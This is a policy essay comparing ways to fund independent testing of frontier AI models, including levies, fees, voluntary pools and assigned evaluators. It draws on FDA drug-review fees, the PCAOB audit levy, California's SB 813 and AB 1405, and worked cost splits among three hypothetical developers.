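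An industry levy is a yearly charge on every firm above a certain size, including firms with nothing to test that year. The body that spends the money usually proposes a budget, a government department approves it, and a formula divides the total among the firms. The body then employs or assigns the evaluators, and firms that don't pay face legal penalties.

In a voluntary pool, firms agree to pay into a common fund. They negotiate the amount among themselves and appoint a manager, who chooses the evaluators. A firm that refuses to join may lose some of its reputation, but nothing else.

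Collecting the money centrally isn't enough to make evaluators independent. If a levy gave each developer a voucher to spend on an evaluator of its choice, evaluators would still want to please developers. In Gujarat, the reforms that made pollution auditors more honest included assigning them at random as well as paying them from a central pool.

### Dividing $60 million among three developers

Suppose a testing body needs $60 million a year, which is between the Institute for Progress's estimates for a limited and an equipped American centre. The three hypothetical developers, with yearly revenue of $30 billion, $3 billion and $300 million, have to provide all of it. Each one pays:

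payment = budget × developer's weight ÷ sum of all the weights

The table shows four possible weights, assuming that the three developers submit eight, three and one models a year and use 80%, 16% and 4% of their combined training compute. The percentages in brackets are shares of each developer's revenue.

| Basis of the split | $30 billion developer | $3 billion developer | $300 million developer |
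|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $20 million (0.07%) | $20 million (0.67%) | $20 million (6.7%) |
| Number of models | $40 million (0.13%) | $15 million (0.5%) | $5 million (1.7%) |
| Training computation | $48 million (0.16%) | $9.6 million (0.32%) | $2.4 million (0.8%) |
| Revenue | $54.1 million (0.18%) | $5.4 million (0.18%) | $0.54 million (0.18%) |

An equal split would cost the smallest developer twice as much as running its own $10 million programme. A split by revenue would cost every developer the same share of its sales, and lawmakers could exempt small firms by ignoring each developer's first $500 million of revenue. The smallest developer would then pay nothing, and the largest would pay about $55.3 million, only $1.3 million more than without the exemption. The levy would not jump suddenly at $500 million, because a developer just above that threshold would owe almost nothing.

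The revenue subject to a levy is harder to define for a company with other businesses. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so a levy on total revenue would make them pay for most of the fund, however few models they trained. A levy on AI revenue alone would encourage them to record AI sales under another heading. A start-up with no revenue would pay nothing under either levy, though the fund could still pay to test its model.

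Splitting the bill by computation would make that start-up contribute. If the three developers used 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in total, the charge would be $2.4 million per 10²⁶ operations. That is about 2% of the roughly $100 million that 10²⁶ operations of training cost in 2023, too little to discourage many training runs. But the charge would have the same weaknesses as a coverage threshold based on computation.

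Measured risk is a good guide to how the fund should spend its money, but a poor basis for setting fees. Charging by risk seems fairest, because the most dangerous models need the most testing, but it would give developers one more reason to want low scores. A high score on a biology test might, for example, raise a developer's bill by $10 million. A small firm's bill could also be very large for its size. If evaluators attributed half of the total risk to the smallest developer's model, that developer would owe $30 million, or 10% of its revenue.

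A per-model fee has a similar drawback, since a developer can save $5 million by submitting one fewer model. It might combine two releases or describe a new model as a minor update. A levy doesn't create this incentive, because the developer pays the same however many models the fund tests.

### What drug-review fees did

American drug companies have paid for reviews of their products since 1992, when Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Before that, taxpayers funded the reviews at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and companies complained about long waits. The law let the agency charge fees and hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to target review times, now ten months for most standard applications and six months for urgent ones. Fees cover about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs.

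In the 2026 fiscal year, the FDA charged about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data. The company owes this fee whatever the FDA later decides, and the agency won't accept the application until the company has paid. Application fees raise a fifth of the money and yearly charges on approved products raise the rest, so the system combines a fee with a levy.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Approval times had begun to fall before the law introduced the fees, so the fees don't explain the whole drop, but the extra reviewers clearly helped. Fees might help AI evaluation less at first, because there are few qualified evaluators to hire.

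The evidence on safety is mixed. According to the same audit, 3.1% of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the law were withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. With so few withdrawals, the difference could easily be chance. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the danger came from the deadlines rather than the fees, but companies that pay for a service usually want a deadline. An AI developer paying $5 million for a test would probably want one too, and evaluators already complain of having too little time.

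The FDA waives the application fee for a firm's first drug if the firm and its affiliates have fewer than 500 employees, but it still reviews the drug in full. An AI fee should likewise exempt small developers from paying but not from testing. Revenue or funds raised would be a better criterion for the waiver than number of employees, because a small team with enough computing power could train a frontier model.

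The main worry about independence is that companies influence the FDA's priorities, more than its decisions on particular drugs. The fee law expires every five years, next in September 2027, and the agency negotiates its performance targets with the industry before Congress renews the law. If it lapsed, the FDA would have to dismiss many of its reviewers. This gives companies influence over how fast the agency works and how it spends the money, even though no company can buy an approval.

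The law limits the damage by letting the FDA collect the fees only if Congress also provides a minimum amount of tax money, so fees can't simply replace taxes. Any fee for AI testing should have the same condition, or Congress might cut the American centre's already small appropriation as soon as the fees came in.

### The levy behind American audits

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Congress created it in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

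The PCAOB's budget for 2026 is $362.1 million. *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026) reported that a levy would supply $306 million, with $280.3 million from public companies and $25.7 million from brokers and dealers.

The levy on public companies works much like the revenue split above, but uses stock-market value instead of revenue. The PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the board sets each company's share by dividing its average market value in the previous year by the total for all paying companies. A company with 0.1% of the total would owe about $280,000 for 2026 (inferred). Ordinary companies worth $75 million or less pay nothing. Investment funds pay only if they are worth more than $500 million, and the formula counts only a tenth of their value.

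Large companies therefore pay most of the levy. When it began, Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit* reported that just under two-thirds of companies would pay $1,000 or less, while the largest 1,000 would pay 87% of the total. This formula would need changes to work for AI, because a privately owned developer has no daily market price.

Companies rarely have a good reason to refuse to pay. Interest on a late payment is 6% a year, but the more serious penalty is that the company's auditor generally can't sign a clean opinion on its accounts until it has paid. The board allows a few exceptions, such as for debts under $50. The threat is effective because public companies need clean opinions. A similar threat wouldn't work in most of the AI industry, where developers can release a model without any outsider's approval. A levy on them would need its own penalties or a link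 to something they need, such as government contracts.

No company can punish the board by withholding its share, but the government can still apply pressure. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, must approve the board's budget and levy. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) notes that the levy can't exceed the board's recoverable expenses. Federal budget rules required the board to hold back $20.6 million of its 2026 budget, even though most of its money comes from industry.

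For 2026, the SEC approved a PCAOB budget 9.4% smaller than the previous year's, with a 52% pay cut for the board's chairman and 42% for the other members. The SEC's chairman argued that the levy "functions as a tax" and that the board had to spend it responsibly (Atkins, 2026, *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*). The board has since approved a smaller budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Some of these cuts may be sensible, but they also show that a levy protects an inspector from individual companies better than from politicians who think the inspector is too strict.

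The PCAOB, sometimes cited as a model for AI evaluation, uses its levy to fund inspections of auditors. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors. A similar levy would be a cheap way to fund back-checks of AI evaluations. If the three hypothetical developers spent $60 million on evaluators they had chosen, repeating a fifth of the work would cost about $12 million, or 0.04% of each developer's sales if split by revenue.

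### A clearinghouse that assigns the evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposes a system closer to the one the researchers tested in Gujarat. A federal clearinghouse would accredit evaluators against minimum standards and assign them to audits, so developers would not choose their own evaluators. Developers that opted in would pay a fee, which would support the evaluators, including new firms.

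Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. They therefore want private evaluators to do the technical work under government supervision. This would spread the work among organisations that don't all answer to the same official. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body, and an administration that wanted lenient audits could put pressure on the officials who accredit and assign evaluators. A random draw among the accredited specialists in each field, with published results, would make it harder for those officials to favour anyone.

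The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the plan because a careless developer could avoid both the cost and the scrutiny by not joining. Careful developers would be the most likely to join, so the clearinghouse's reports might mainly cover the models that need them least.

Developers need a reason to join. A profit-seeking developer will opt in if:

extra profit from customers' trust + savings from lower legal risk > fee

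Suppose the fee is 0.18% of revenue, as in the split by revenue, and each developer keeps half of every extra dollar of sales. Without a legal benefit, sales would have to rise by 0.36% to cover the fee. That is possible, since a bank or hospital might well prefer an independently tested model. But the developer would also risk a bad report, and a developer that expected to do badly would need a far larger reward to take part. Governments could provide that reward by buying only from developers that took part, although this wouldn't affect a developer that didn't want government customers.

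### California's voluntary verifiers

California has passed a law providing for independent AI evaluators but has not created a fund to pay them. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs) by the start of 2028. An IVO is an auditor the state has designated as an expert in assessing the risks of AI systems.

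The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency no power to charge fees. An IVO may accept "reasonable market rates" from the developer it assesses, provided the payment doesn't depend on the results. No developer has to hire an IVO, so developers keep the power to choose their evaluators. IVOs will have to report each year any funding changes that bear on their independence, so outsiders may at least be able to see when one comes to depend on a single client.

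CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill would have let a state commission charge fees to IVOs and applicants to cover its own costs. Legislators removed both the commission and the fees. Evaluators, rather than developers, would have paid these fees, which would have funded supervision rather than testing.

The original bill also offered developers a much stronger reason to take part. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Dropping the presumption was probably wise, because a developer that wanted legal protection more than information would have looked for the easiest certificate to get.

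Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law will have to register with the state and pay a yearly fee. Auditors will also be forbidden to negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). This rule addresses one of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, at least for the audits the law covers. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final summary contains no such ban.

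The registration fee could burden small evaluators. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accountancy firm could easily afford that, but a small non-profit might have to cut a member of staff. The state presumably wants more evaluators, and charging developers instead would spare them the expense.

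Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". OpenAI called them a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement. Illinois's audit requirement goes further, but it also leaves large developers to hire their own auditors.

### Licensed verifiers and the race to be lenient

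The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft that would have created licensed IVOs, is stricter than California's law. It would have required a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue to retain a licensed IVO and undergo an audit every six months. The director of the federal AI centre would have licensed the IVOs and charged application and renewal fees, but only to cover the cost of running the scheme. The developer would have chosen its own IVO and presumably paid it directly.

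The draft sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for developers that refuse, and counts each day as a separate violation. A single violation that continued for a year could cost a developer up to $365 million, or 12% of revenue for the hypothetical developer with $3 billion in revenue. The smallest of the three hypothetical developers would be exempt.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that IVOs should compete. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, wants government to set safety standards and a "competitive marketplace" of licensed experts to check whether AI systems meet them. Competition could lower prices and encourage better methods. But developers might also choose the least demanding IVO, and even conscientious IVOs would then have to relax their standards or lose clients.

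The draft contains several defences against this. The director would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified turned out not to control catastrophic risks adequately. The director could also order extra audits as back-checks, to reproduce earlier findings.

Another clause would protect licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had audited, except in cases of wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few small organisations would audit a frontier model, because one lawsuit over a $1 billion disaster could ruin them. But immunity this broad would also remove a strong reason to be thorough. Capping an IVO's liability at a fixed sum that it could insure against would be safer.

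The simplest defence would be to stop developers from choosing their own IVOs. The centre could instead assign licensed IVOs and pay them from a levy. IVOs could still compete on quality if the centre gave more work to those whose findings held up in back-checks. The draft already provides for the licences, access and penalties this would require, but its audit rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, which is hardly enough time to build such a system.

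### Voluntary pools

Developers could set up a pool without waiting for Congress, and Anthropic, one of the largest, has endorsed the idea. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the company's policy framework, which calls for government money or "pooled funding" so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer.

The industry already has a small pooled fund, the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum launched in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The fund makes research grants, mainly for better ways to evaluate models, and doesn't assign evaluators to new releases from Forum members. Granting all its launch money in a single year would have covered about a sixth of the $60 million budget above.

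Koivula and Tlaie propose a much larger fund that would select and pay the evaluators itself. They cite an early success of this approach in Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers after a brewery explosion in 1865. The association grew into the TÜV, a group of inspection bodies that now check cars and medical devices. Boiler owners had a strong reason to join, since an explosion would destroy their own property. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on other people, so developers have less reason to pay.

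Under the plan, each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie put this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Six such companies would raise between $60 million and $300 million a year, and contributions would grow as the industry expanded. However, capital spending is an unreliable measure of a developer's size, because a developer that rents its chips may own very little. The cloud company that bought the chips would then have to contribute on the developer's behalf.

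A pool also depends on its largest member. If the $30 billion developer left the $60 million pool and the other two kept paying the same share of revenue, only $6 million would remain. That risk could put pressure on the fund's manager when choosing an evaluator for that developer. Members could reduce the pressure by paying several years' contributions in advance, with no refund if they left. Philanthropic money would also help, but replacing the largest member's contribution would take tens of millions of dollars a year.

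Joint action by competitors also raises antitrust questions, because American law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Paying jointly for safety tests is unlikely to break that rule by itself. The risk is greater if members agree to delay every model until the pool approves it, or if they exclude a newcomer whose customers expect it to have the pool's approval. A pool that bought most of the world's evaluations could also hold down evaluators' pay, which would drive specialists back to working for developers.

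Koivula and Tlaie would have an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The AI Safety Fund initially had such a manager, the Meridian Institute. An outside manager would make it harder for members to exchange secrets or exclude rivals, but it can't make an unlawful agreement lawful. The fund would also need to admit any developer on published terms and let each member decide when to release its models. A compulsory levy avoids most of the legal problem, because the law sets the payments and the companies don't have to agree on anything.
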